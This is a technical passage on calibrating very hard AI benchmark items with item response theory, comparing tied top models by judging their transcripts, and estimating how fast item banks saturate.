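Software can still produce a finite estimate with Firth's penalty, which Jewsbury and Nydick recommend and which works in the same way as weighted likelihood does for a perfect record. With the discrimination fixed at 1, it gives b = 2 + ln 61 = 6.11 for the thirty failures and 6.80 for sixty. The penalty is useful for keeping a program running when a few items among thousands have too little data, but for an unsolved item the estimate mostly reflects how many models tried it.

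### When old and new never overlap

A new model that solves some of the new items is not enough to calibrate them if it also solves every old item and no old model solves any new item.

Fischer (1981), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model*, worked out when abilities and difficulties have a finite joint estimate. With incomplete data, they have one only if a certain directed graph is completely connected. One way to draw the graph is to treat each answer as a match between a model and an item, which the model wins if it solves the item and loses otherwise, and to draw an arrow from the winner to the loser. The graph is completely connected if you can get from every model and item to every other by following the arrows.

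In the case above, the new model solves every old item, and the old models fail every new item. Every arrow between the two groups therefore points from new to old, so no path leads from old to new. The program can move the new model and the new items up the scale together by any amount, and each move makes the observed answers more probable.

For a numerical example, put thirty old models and twenty old items at 2, and the new model and ten new items at 2 + Δ, all with a = 1. The new model solves half of the new items, which fixes its position relative to them. The new model's 20 successes on old items and the old models' 300 failures on new items then have the likelihood

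$$L(\Delta)=\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}\right)^{320}.$$

This rises towards 1 as Δ grows and never peaks. The 95% lower limit on Δ is 4.67. Doubling the number of old and new items raises that limit to 5.36 but still gives no upper limit.

The data can split into disconnected subsets even when every model has answered every item. Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data* calls this a "Guttman split" and says that it usually shows up as a big gap in the estimates. The program then reports one of infinitely many possible solutions, and Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that only measures within one connected subset are directly comparable. A tester can force a solution by adding an assumption. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* gives the example of assuming that two groups of examinees have equal average ability because the organisers assigned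 them at random, but says that such constraints are partly arbitrary. That assumption would be plainly false for a new AI model.

Δ can be estimated once at least one answer goes the other way, meaning that an old model solves a new item or the new model fails an old one. If just one of the 320 answers does so, the likelihood peaks at Δ = ln 319 = 5.77, with a standard error of 1.00. A useful estimate takes about ten such answers, which give Δ = 3.43 with a standard error of 0.32.

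A wrong answer key for an old item also creates a false link, because it marks the new model's correct answer as a failure. The tester should read the answers that create a link before relying on it, which is quick because there are so few.

Testers can create overlap by adding models of intermediate ability or items of intermediate difficulty. A smaller model from the new model's developer might fail some old items and solve some new ones. Giving the best old models more thinking time may also let them solve a few new items. Intermediate items are probably the most reliable option, because every later model can take them too.

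### Getting more out of failed items

Knowing only that a model failed a hard item gives very little information about the item. There are ways to collect more, but each needs an assumption that nobody can check until a model solves the item.

| Source | What it provides | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | a success rate too small to see in one attempt | rare successes follow the same curve as common ones |
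| Token probabilities | how close a model came to choosing the right option | a higher probability means the model is closer to solving the item |
| Partial credit or subtasks | the difficulty of the early steps | the last step is not much harder than the others |
| Human experts | evidence that the item can be solved, and a difficulty for people | people and AI models find the same items hard |
| Easier variants | items of intermediate difficulty | the change that makes a variant easier has a predictable effect |
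| Item features | a difficulty before anyone has answered | the pattern among solved items continues beyond them |

### Repeated attempts

A model that fails an item once may solve it on the hundredth attempt. The table shows how many independent attempts a model at θ = 2 needs to have a 95% chance of solving an item with a = 1 at least once.

| Difficulty | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed |
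|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 24 |
| 6 | 1.8% | about 165 |
| 8 | 0.25% | about 1,210 |
| 10 | 0.03% | about 8,930 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 2.7, so repeated attempts extend the scale by a few units at most. Even if all attempts fail, they raise the lower limit on the item's difficulty. After 2,500 failures by this one model, that limit is 8.73.

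That figure is too optimistic, because repeated attempts by one model give less information about an item's difficulty than attempts by many models. A model that lacks one fact an item requires may fail every time, even if the item is easy for other models of the same ability. If models' log-odds of success on an item vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 1, no number of attempts by a single model can reduce the error in b below 1. Ten independent models would reduce it to 0.32. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) also note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking a fixed model again can reduce noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker.

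*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated attempts can help on items that models sometimes solve. Its method, Beta-IRT, replaces right-or-wrong answers with success rates or probabilities, and assumes that these vary around the usual logistic curve according to a beta distribution. In a simulation with 100 questions of equal discrimination, two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly (an error below 0.05), whereas similar accuracy with right-or-wrong answers took at least 64 test-takers.

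The two simulated test-takers supplied unusually good data, though. The noise in each success rate had a standard deviation of one percentage point, and achieving that precision on a question with a 50% success rate would take about 2,500 attempts. The questions were also easy enough to be solved at least occasionally. Their difficulties followed a standard normal distribution, so the hardest of 100 would typically have a difficulty near 2.5, and a test-taker of average ability would solve it about 8% of the time. Noise of one percentage point would completely hide a true success rate of 0.2%.

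For the experiment with real repeated attempts, Truong and colleagues collected up to 2,500 answers from each of 12 models on 120 questions. They calibrated the questions on eight models and tested the other four with 50 attempts per question. The method predicted how the chance of at least one success grows with more attempts, and in 100 random splits it was more accurate than the traditional approach for nearly every model and benchmark. But they first removed questions with extremely low success rates, because these don't help to tell models apart. The experiment therefore supports the method for items that models solve now and then, and leaves out the ones that no model can solve. (A success rate of exactly zero would also need a replacement value, as perfect scores do in Epoch AI's index.)

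### Token probabilities

On a multiple-choice item, a language model assigns a probability to each option. A model that assigns 20% to the right option and one that assigns 2% may both answer wrongly, and they then get the same right-or-wrong score. Using the probabilities distinguishes them without extra attempts.

Truong and colleagues tested this on 6,612 model checkpoints from pretraining, using 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The models were trained on 25 data mixtures, and the aim was to predict from small models which mixture would produce the best large model. They calibrated on models from five mixtures, then tested models from the other 20 with only 50 questions per benchmark. Their method did better than the alternatives on four benchmarks, matched the best traditional method on three, and failed to find a trend on the other three, where nearly all the questions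 were equally difficult.

Truong and colleagues also estimated abilities from the easier half of a benchmark and used them to predict performance on the harder half, with low error. The difficulties of the harder half came from models' earlier answers to those same questions, so the result shows that ability estimates carry over from easy items to hard ones once both are calibrated. It does not test prediction on uncalibrated items. Truong and colleagues list the need for calibrated difficulties as a limitation.

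Many of the strongest models provide no usable token probabilities, either because the developer doesn't release them or because the model reasons at length before it answers. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response method therefore fits token probabilities and right-or-wrong answers together, with one ability for each model and one curve for each item. It treats a probability of 0.7 as seven tenths of a correct answer.

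In the simulations, adding probabilities from 50 models to right-or-wrong answers from 100 models improved the item estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from 100 further models. Adding right-or-wrong answers to probabilities from 100 models, however, at first made the estimates worse, because the program gave the noisier right-or-wrong data equal weight. Both results assume that a model's probability for the right option equals its chance of answering correctly.

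Real data didn't fit that assumption well. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,465 model entries with probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 with right-or-wrong answers from HELM, and 22 that appeared in both. For the 22 shared models, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring format. A model that gives the right option a 60% probability on every question scores 0.6 on average probability but 100% on right-or-wrong answers. If a tester calibrates hard items with old models' probabilities and then scores a new model on right-or-wrong answers, some of the apparent gain in ability will come from the change in scoring.

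Probabilities also seem to be least informative on hard subjects. The program gave a discrimination of zero to 121 of 270 items in high school mathematics, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. A discrimination of zero means that stronger models did not put more probability on the right option. When an item's curve is nearly flat, its estimated difficulty can take almost any value, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that a single such item can dominate an average.

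### Partial credit, easier variants and human experts

Partial credit gives each item several levels, such as "found the bug", "wrote a fix" and "passed all tests". In the graded response model, each level k has its own difficulty:

$$P(\text{score}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}.$$

*Online Calibration of Polytomous Items Under the Graded Response Model* extends both EM methods to such items. With 700 test-takers per item, both methods gave reasonable estimates, and items with three score levels were estimated more accurately than items with two. Few AI calibration pools have 700 independent models, but partial scores still help to estimate the discrimination parameter *a*, which plain failures can't do. The lower score levels can also link old and new models.

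If no model gets full credit, we still have only a lower limit on the difficulty of the top level, just as for an ordinary unsolved item. A model that completes four steps of a proof may be close to completing the fifth or nowhere near it.

Easier variants, made by adding a hint, shrinking the problem or supplying an intermediate result, have a similar weakness. Old models that solve the variant provide the missing overlap, but testers can't know how much the change reduces difficulty until some model has solved both versions. Making the same change to items that models already solve, and measuring how much easier they become, can help estimate the effect.

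Human experts can show that an item is solvable even when every available model fails it. To place the item on the AI scale, the experts must also answer some calibrated items. If they solve 90% of items at b = 2 and 50% of the new ones, the new items are about ln 9 = 2.2 units harder, at b = 4.2. With fifty experts per item, the standard error of each new difficulty would be about 0.28. This method assumes that the difficulty gap is the same for AI models, which may not be true. For example, a long calculation that exhausts people can be trivial for a model. The tester can check the assumption by comparing how experts and models rank the calibrated items by difficulty.

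### Difficulty predicted from item features

Duolingo adds so many computer-generated items to its English test that it can't first collect hundreds of answers to each one. Instead, it predicts the items' parameters from their content. Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, trained a small neural network to make these predictions and tested it on items left out of its training.

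The experiments used two tasks. In one, the test-taker decides whether a string of letters is a real English word (3,326 items, 46 features). In the other, the test-taker completes a word in a sentence (585 items, 15 features). The features include word length and how often the word appears in a large collection of texts. A fifth of the items went into the test set. The measure was log-loss, the average penalty for giving the observed answers a low probability.

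On the word-completion task, the network reached a log-loss of 0.431. One faulty version gave every item the same parameters and scored 0.482, so the features reduced the loss by about 11%. On the real-word task, they reduced it from 0.521 to 0.506, or only 3%. Adding a language model's numerical representations of the text raised the word-completion loss to 0.478, probably because there were too few items to learn from.

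These results come from items that people can solve, and the test items were a random sample from the same pool as the training items. For hard AI items, a random split doesn't test whether predictions extend to harder items, just as a random split of models doesn't test whether they extend to stronger models. A fairer check would train on the easier items and predict the difficulty of the hardest ones. It would also need features that affect difficulty for AI models, since word frequency won't help with research mathematics.

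Predicted difficulties are still useful as a starting point, provided the program keeps their uncertainty. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes "soft scoring", which averages over the possible item parameters so that poorly calibrated items have less influence on the score. For an item with discrimination a = 1 and an uncertainty of about 1 in its difficulty, this is roughly equivalent to lowering a to 0.85. Soft scoring assumes that the errors of different items are independent. If the predicted difficulties of all the new items are too low by the same amount, giving more of them doesn't correct the resulting error in the score.

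### The first solver

If a new model solves the item that thirty models at θ = 2 failed, in one attempt, and its failures on other items show that its ability is 5, the item's most probable difficulty is 5.76, with a standard error of 1.06. This is above the new model's ability because the thirty failures outweigh the one success. The 95% lower limit from the failures is still 4.25. The success adds an upper limit of 7.94, the difficulty at which a model at 5 would succeed only 5% of the time. This range is a big improvement on having no upper limit, but it is far too wide for scoring.

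If the new model solved every calibrated item, even that upper limit disappears, because its ability could as easily be 10 as 5. If its ability were 10, the most probable difficulty would be 7.75, with a standard error of 2.35. Winsteps has a similar example in which the test-takers split cleanly into those who solved an item and those who failed it, and the distance between the two groups is unknown.

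When a model first solves the item, the tester should have it try again. If a model at θ = 5 succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its results alone put the item's difficulty at 2.80 when a = 1. But the chance that thirty models at θ = 2 would all fail such an item is only about 1 in 70,000. So either a is not 1, the older models' failures are not independent, or the success is not genuine. If only the value of a is wrong, it has to be at least about 1.5 to make the thirty failures reasonably likely. If the model saw the answer in training, its success is not evidence of the item's difficulty. Reading the model's work may show which explanation is right.

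### Updating the bank without moving old scores

An item's difficulty estimate will change as more models solve it, and the tester doesn't want every old score to change too. The simplest protection, which Choi recommends, is to freeze the parameters of the old items. Jewsbury and Nydick also calibrate each new item separately and estimate ability only from the old items, so that a faulty new item can't affect the abilities used to calibrate it. But if a model solves every old item, its ability estimate depends on the prior, and so do the new items' parameter estimates. The new hard items should therefore stay provisional until there is real overlap with the old ones.

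Old models should also keep the scores they earned on the old items. If a model at θ = 2 has a standard error of 0.3, failing one item at b = 6 would lower its score by less than 0.002. Failing a hundred such items would lower it by about 0.14, even though nobody expected the model to solve them.

Sometimes a tester has to recalibrate everything, for example after changing the prompts or the grading. The old and new scales then differ by a shift and a stretch, and the tester estimates both from the shared items:

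$$\theta_{\text{old}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new}}+B,\qquad b_{\text{old}}=A\,b_{\text{new}}+B,\qquad a_{\text{old}}=a_{\text{new}}/A.$$

Errors in A matter most for the hardest items. If the shared items centre on zero and A is 5% too high, an item at b = 1 shifts by 0.05, but one at b = 6 shifts by 0.30. The shared items should therefore include the hardest items whose difficulty can be estimated reliably.

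The difficulty of some shared items also changes over time. *How much item drift is too much?* describes the usual check, which compares an item's fixed difficulty with the difficulty estimated from the new data. Testers commonly stop using an item as an anchor if the two differ too much. An AI item may become easier because its answer has spread online, so a large drop in difficulty is a reason to suspect contamination.

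Duolingo's method for its constantly changing item bank shows that relinking can work well with plenty of data. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) calibrated four quarters of data separately, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They linked the quarters through shared items and combined the results, counting the prior only once. The combined estimates of item location correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data, and typically differed from them by 0.129. The reported uncertainties were slightly too small, by about 9% for the items with the fewest answers.

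When the answers to an item add too little to its predicted parameters, the program uses the prediction. This would probably happen with an item that every model failed, so its place on the scale would come from its features. The method also assumes that each period has different test-takers. AI testers often run the same models again, and treating those runs as new evidence would make the estimates look too precise.

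### The procedure in order

The numerical thresholds below are proposals based on the arithmetic above.

1. Audit each new item, and have at least one expert solve it. Freeze the parameters of the old items.
2. Run the strongest models from several developers on the new items, with at least 20 attempts each. Record partial credit, and token probabilities where they exist, but keep them apart from the right-or-wrong results.
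3. For each item that no model solved, record a lower limit on difficulty. Use the highest plausible discrimination and one model per family, and leave the upper limit blank.
4. Check the arrows between old and new. If fewer than ten answers link the new group back to the old one, or if they all come from one model or one item, add items of intermediate difficulty before estimating anything.
5. Give the remaining unsolved items a provisional difficulty with a wide uncertainty, based on experts, variants or features. The program may use it to choose items, but published scores should not depend on it.
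6. When a model first solves an item, read its work, check for contamination and run it 20 more times. Replace the lower limit with a range only if other failures set an upper limit on the solver's ability.
7. Re-estimate the item after each new solver, with the old items still frozen. Start using it for scores when its standard error is below 0.5, which takes at least four independent solvers if a = 1.
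8. Give the extended bank a new version number. Keep old scores as they are, and rescore only the models that had reached the top of the old bank.

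## Comparing all-correct models by how they solve the items

Calibrating harder items takes time, and until they are ready, the strongest models stay tied because they all answered every item correctly. Their transcripts still differ, where a transcript is the full text of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, any commands it ran and their output. For example, one model may find a software bug immediately, while another tries several fixes first.

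*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether differences in how models solve items predict their ability on harder items. The best method predicted this ability quite well in coding and cybersecurity, but much less reliably in mathematics and science.

### Simulating saturation with past models

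The researchers grouped models into half-years by release date. For each half-year's models (the targets), they used the models from the previous half-year as references with known abilities. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods had to predict each target's ability on the unsaturated items. They saw only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated item, so they could not use differences in correctness.

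The main results cover 16 open-weight target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. There were four domains, each combining easy and hard benchmarks: science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each domain and period, the researchers sampled up to 100 saturated items, spread evenly over the range of difficulty. They compared four kinds of method:

- Transcript features: a regression on 13 countable properties, such as length, number of tool calls and how often the model hedges or corrects itself.
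- Embeddings: a regression on a numerical representation of the text.
- Absolute scoring: an AI judge reads one transcript and rates the model's capability from 1 to 10.
- Pairwise judging: an AI judge reads two correct transcripts for the same item and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model.

The baseline gave every target the mean ability of the reference models.

### From judgments to an ability estimate

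In pairwise judging, the judge is one of the three strongest reference models, and it sees each pair of transcripts in both orders. Suppose it picks the target over a reference model r in w of n judgments on one benchmark. The program calculates

$$\ell=\ln\frac{w+1}{n-w+1},\qquad \hat\theta=\theta_r+\frac{\ell}{k}.$$

Here k is the judge's sensitivity, or how fast its log-odds of picking a model rise with that model's lead in ability. The program estimates k from comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are already known. It then averages the estimates over references and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more precise, and adds a normal prior with the mean and variance of the reference abilities.

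For example, if k is 0.8 and the judge picks the target in 30 of 40 judgments, the target is estimated at 1.3 units above the reference. The estimated difference rises to 4.6 if the judge picks the target all 40 times, and to 5.5 if it does so 80 out of 80 times. A unanimous judge therefore creates the same problem as an all-correct record, because the estimate grows with the number of comparisons. The prior limits this growth by pulling the target towards the reference mean, which is the wrong direction for a model that is far ahead.

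### How large the errors were

The table gives the mean squared errors for the 16 targets.

| Domain | Baseline | Transcript features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
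| All four | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had a typical error of 0.51 units of ability, compared with 1.17 for the baseline, so its squared error was about a fifth as large. Across all domains combined, it was the only method that significantly beat the baseline in a test that also penalised unstable predictions. Within single domains, its advantage was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

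The reference mean is an easy baseline to beat, though, because newer models are usually stronger. In coding, average ability rose by about 1.2 units from the early-2025 models to the late-2025 ones. Adding the same gain again would have predicted the early-2026 models with a squared error of about 0.14, close to the 0.11 that pairwise judging achieved. (The comparison is rough, because the 0.14 uses the study's published abilities on all items and the 0.11 uses only unsaturated ones.)

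Testers need to know whether judges can rank models within a cohort, because a release date can't separate two models that come out in the same month. The early-2026 coding results are weak evidence that they can. The eight models' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.33, which is also the typical error of the judging, so the judges placed the group well but didn't clearly order its members. The late-2025 results are stronger evidence, because those eight models were much more spread out, with a variance of 0.62 compared with a squared error of 0.17.

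### What the judges used

The researchers removed parts of the transcripts to see which mattered. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the squared error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Hiding tool calls and their output raised it from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding, even though they make up about half of the transcript text in both domains. The models' ordinary messages hardly mattered anywhere. Cutting any one third of each transcript did little harm, except in science and, more so, in cybersecurity, where the last third mattered most.

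A worked example in the study gives some reason for caution about what the judges reward. Two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a quantum system. The weaker one recalled a standard result, and the stronger one wrote out a derivation about three times as long. The judge picked the stronger model in both orders because of its rigour, but didn't detect a false statement in the derivation, that the squares of two eigenvalues sum to 1 (they sum to 2). The judge picked the right model, but it could have picked a weaker, wordier model for the same reason.

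More judgments do not remove this kind of bias. In mathematics for early 2026, the error grew as the judge saw more items. Averaging three judges generally gave about the same error as the best single judge.

### Where pairwise judging failed

The researchers repeated the test on science and mathematics for every half-year from early 2024 to early 2026, which gives ten cases. Pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline in four of them, three in mathematics and one in science.

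The worst of the ten cases was mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared among the targets. The judges and references came from late 2024 and did not reason at length before answering. The squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning targets but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose predictions were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges roughly halved the error to 3.37, so unfamiliar text explains at most part of it.

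Older references also gave larger errors. In science, the error for early-2026 targets was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023.

In the main analysis, weaker models could still fail some "saturated" items. The researchers therefore repeated it using only items that every reference and target model had solved. This stricter definition of saturation comes closest to the situation of a tester whose models all answer every item correctly. The table gives the squared error of pairwise judging as a fraction of the baseline's.

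| Domain | Solved by the three best references | Solved by every model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |

Part of the change comes from the target abilities, which the researchers had to re-estimate because the discarded items joined the unsaturated set. Even so, the method kept most of its advantage in coding and lost it in science. The researchers suggest that short science answers leave little room for models to differ, while two models can work through a long coding task in very different ways.

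### Stronger and closed models

Error grew as targets moved further above the strongest reference model for the other three methods, but not for pairwise judging in any domain. This is encouraging, but the distances were short. According to the study's published abilities, none of the 16 targets was more than about 0.9 units above its strongest reference. The five reasoning models that the judges underrated in early 2025 were 0.8 to 1.5 units above their strongest references. Those models were also of a new kind, so we can't tell how much of the underrating came from distance alone.

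Closed models add another difficulty because their developers usually hide the reasoning. The researchers tested six closed models on coding: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six by varying amounts when reasoning was hidden for all models.

### Tokens, time and cost

It is simpler to count the tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) each model needed, but nobody can say in advance whether a stronger model should need more or fewer.

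*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the length of an AI model's reasoning to an item response model. Each AI model has an ability θ and a speed τ, which is lower for models that reason at greater length, with a correlation ρ between the two across models. On four sets of mathematics problems, ρ was strongly negative for open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models tended to reason for longer. Many items that separated the models poorly by accuracy still separated them by reasoning length.

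In this method, reasoning length affects the ability estimate only through the prior. If τ is known, the prior on ability has mean ρτ and variance 1 − ρ². In the twenty-item example with ρ = −0.8, an all-correct model whose reasoning length puts it two standard deviations towards the long end (τ = −2) would get a posterior mode of 3.23, and one with average length would get 2.58. This breaks the tie, but both estimates are below the 3.54 given by a standard normal prior, because knowing the length narrows the prior and so increases shrinkage.

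Among newer and larger models the relationship often runs the other way. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 used 7,500 tokens per problem on average and Opus 4.6 used 28,600, at nearly the same accuracy. In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model was far more accurate than the smallest and wrote 4.4 times less. (They chose problems on which token use varied a lot, so ordinary gaps are probably smaller.)

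Token counts also depend on how wordy a model is and on its thinking-effort setting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) found that some models use up to nine times as many tokens as others per unit of work, and that wordy models tend to be wordy on every benchmark. In Du and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's token count rose from 4,700 to 13,300 between its medium and highest settings, and its accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. Patel and colleagues found that several model families span 0.6 to 0.9 logits between their lowest and highest thinking levels. Comparisons also need to use the same items, because *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that token count mainly tracks how hard a puzzle is.

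Cost also depends on the developer's pricing. In Du and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at about the same accuracy, yet its run cost half as much. Elapsed time depends on the hardware and how busy it is. Neither cost nor elapsed time is a good measure for comparing the ability of models from different developers.

A better use of effort settings is to lower them. Models that tie at full effort may fail different items when given less time to reason, and those failures can be analyzed like any other wrong answers. But the resulting ranking measures ability under a time limit and may not hold at full effort.

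### Consistency over repeated runs

A model that solved every item once may fail some of them on a second try. In the twenty-item example, with 20 runs per item, a model at θ = 4 should fail about 48 of the 400 attempts and a model at θ = 6 about 7.

That calculation wrongly assumes that runs are independent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its runs. If each run had independently had a 58% chance of success, the model would almost never have solved a task in all 20 runs, but it did so on 47% of the tasks. Twenty runs on one item therefore give far less information than single runs on twenty items. The ranking also depended on the measure, with GPT-6 Astra fifth by average success and second by the share of tasks it solved every time.

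Consistency also differs from ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and measured consistency as the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is a model's success rate on a task. A model that always fails gets the top score of 1. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. A tester should therefore compare consistency only on items that all the models normally solve, where lower consistency means more failures.

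Even there, rare failures may come from timeouts, broken tools or careless mistakes. If 2% of attempts fail for such reasons, a model of unlimited ability would fail 8 of the 400, about as many as a model at θ = 6 without them. Reading the failed runs is the only way to tell these cases apart.

### Quality of the solution

On some tasks, a solution can pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing fixes that AI agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025. Scoring quality as well would separate some models that now tie. But maintainers may also reject a fix because it ignores a project's conventions. METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on capability, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

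Rubrics list separate criteria for a good answer, which makes quality scores easier to reproduce. Patel and colleagues use them for 528 of their 820 problems, with a median of six criteria each. Their five AI judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, and the scoring model estimates and subtracts these differences. A tester who adds rubrics to old items has to regrade the calibration models and recalibrate the items, because the new scores measure something slightly different.

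### Adding this evidence to a lower limit

None of these signals should raise the lower limit, which comes only from right and wrong answers. The tester can report them next to it on a separate line, such as "judges preferred model A to model B in 70% of comparisons on items that both solved". The tester should calculate the uncertainty of that figure by resampling items, since several judgments on one item are not independent. Comparing two new models this way goes slightly beyond the evidence, because *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compared new models only with reference models and never with each other.

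Pairwise judging is worth including in a report if the references are less than a year old and include the strongest models available, and if the method has recently beaten a simple trend in the same domain. These conditions are currently met mostly in coding and cybersecurity. In the study, removing strong references hurt the results much more than removing weak ones. Judging the models from one half-year cost $55 to $105, and about $6 was enough to beat the baseline in those two domains, so a tester can afford to repeat the check on past models before each use.

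If judges place an all-correct model well above a safety threshold, that is a good reason to add safeguards early or speed up work on the harder items. A low placement does not show that the model is below the threshold, because the judges placed the first reasoning models two to three units too low in mathematics.

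## How fast an item bank loses its hard end

Judging transcripts can separate some tied models for a while, but the tester eventually needs harder items. Writing, auditing and calibrating them takes months, so the tester has to estimate how long the current items will last.

### Three dates in the life of a bank

Problems start when a bank is first used to test a model above its calibrated range. Later, several models solve all the hardest items and tie for the top score. At full saturation, the leading models from nearly all the main developers score near the maximum.

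Epoch AI's September 2026 table of index scores shows how far apart these dates can be. Suppose a bank could measure models up to 155 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first model above that level, GPT-5.2 Pro, came out on 11 December 2025. By 5 March 2026 there were four, all from OpenAI, and by 13 August eight developers had at least one. The whole decline would have taken eight months. (Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the dates are approximate.)

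A fixed benchmark is still usable after the first model exceeds its range, because that model gets the highest percentage and the others still get different ones. An adaptive test is supposed to estimate each model's ability, but it can give only a lower limit for a model that exceeds its range. That model is usually the one people most want to measure. The problem is easy to miss because the rest of the leaderboard looks normal.

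### How quickly benchmarks have saturated

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI seems to use "saturate" to mean that scores are so close to 100% that models of widely different capability get almost the same score.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a stricter definition. A benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They measure this with an index that compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, on a benchmark of n items:

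$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}.$$

In a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. High saturation was common even among new benchmarks. The share was 43% among those released in the past two years and 55% among those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant.

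The index is a poor guide for adaptive testing, though. The table applies it to three imaginary benchmarks with 400 items each. The last column uses the ordinary standard error, with n in place of √n.

| Best model | Fifth-best model | Index as published | Index with the ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 96% | 93% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 41% | 0.72 | 0.00 |

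On the first benchmark, one model solves nearly every item, and the index is close to zero because that model is so far ahead of the fifth-ranked model. On the last, half the items are still unsolved, yet the index is in the highly saturated range. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation, but their formula can't distinguish it from saturation because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling.

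They chose √n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Using n instead keeps the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same band out of five. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends heavily on that choice.

They also found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test set private made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger test sets were less saturated, but this is partly an artifact of the formula, because adding items shrinks the standard error.

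METR's task suites ran out of hard tasks faster than most benchmarks did. METR treats a suite as too easy once its measurements are no longer reliable, whether or not several models tie. It published its first time horizons in March 2025 and released a larger suite on 29 January 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Metavert counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the larger suite, up from 14. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a week after that suite, and the interval around its time horizon already extended far past the longest task.

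On 2 April, Lee wrote that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". Five weeks later METR added its notice about unreliable measurements, so the larger suite had lasted just over three months. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on 20 November, more than six months after the notice. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the larger suite.

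FrontierMath shows how badly a forecast can mislead a planner. GPT-5 scored 27% on it in August 2025, in Epoch AI's data. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026. As Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), models reached 94% by September. A tester who relied on the forecast would have expected two thirds of the problems to be unsolved at the end of the year, and would have seen no hurry to write more. (Some of the rise may come from Epoch AI's corrections in June.)

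### Calculating a bank's life

A benchmark's life is roughly its useful width divided by the yearly gain of the strongest models. If its expected score follows a logistic curve with slope α, and the best model gains g points a year, the time for the best score to rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$T=\frac{1}{\alpha g}\left(\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right).$$

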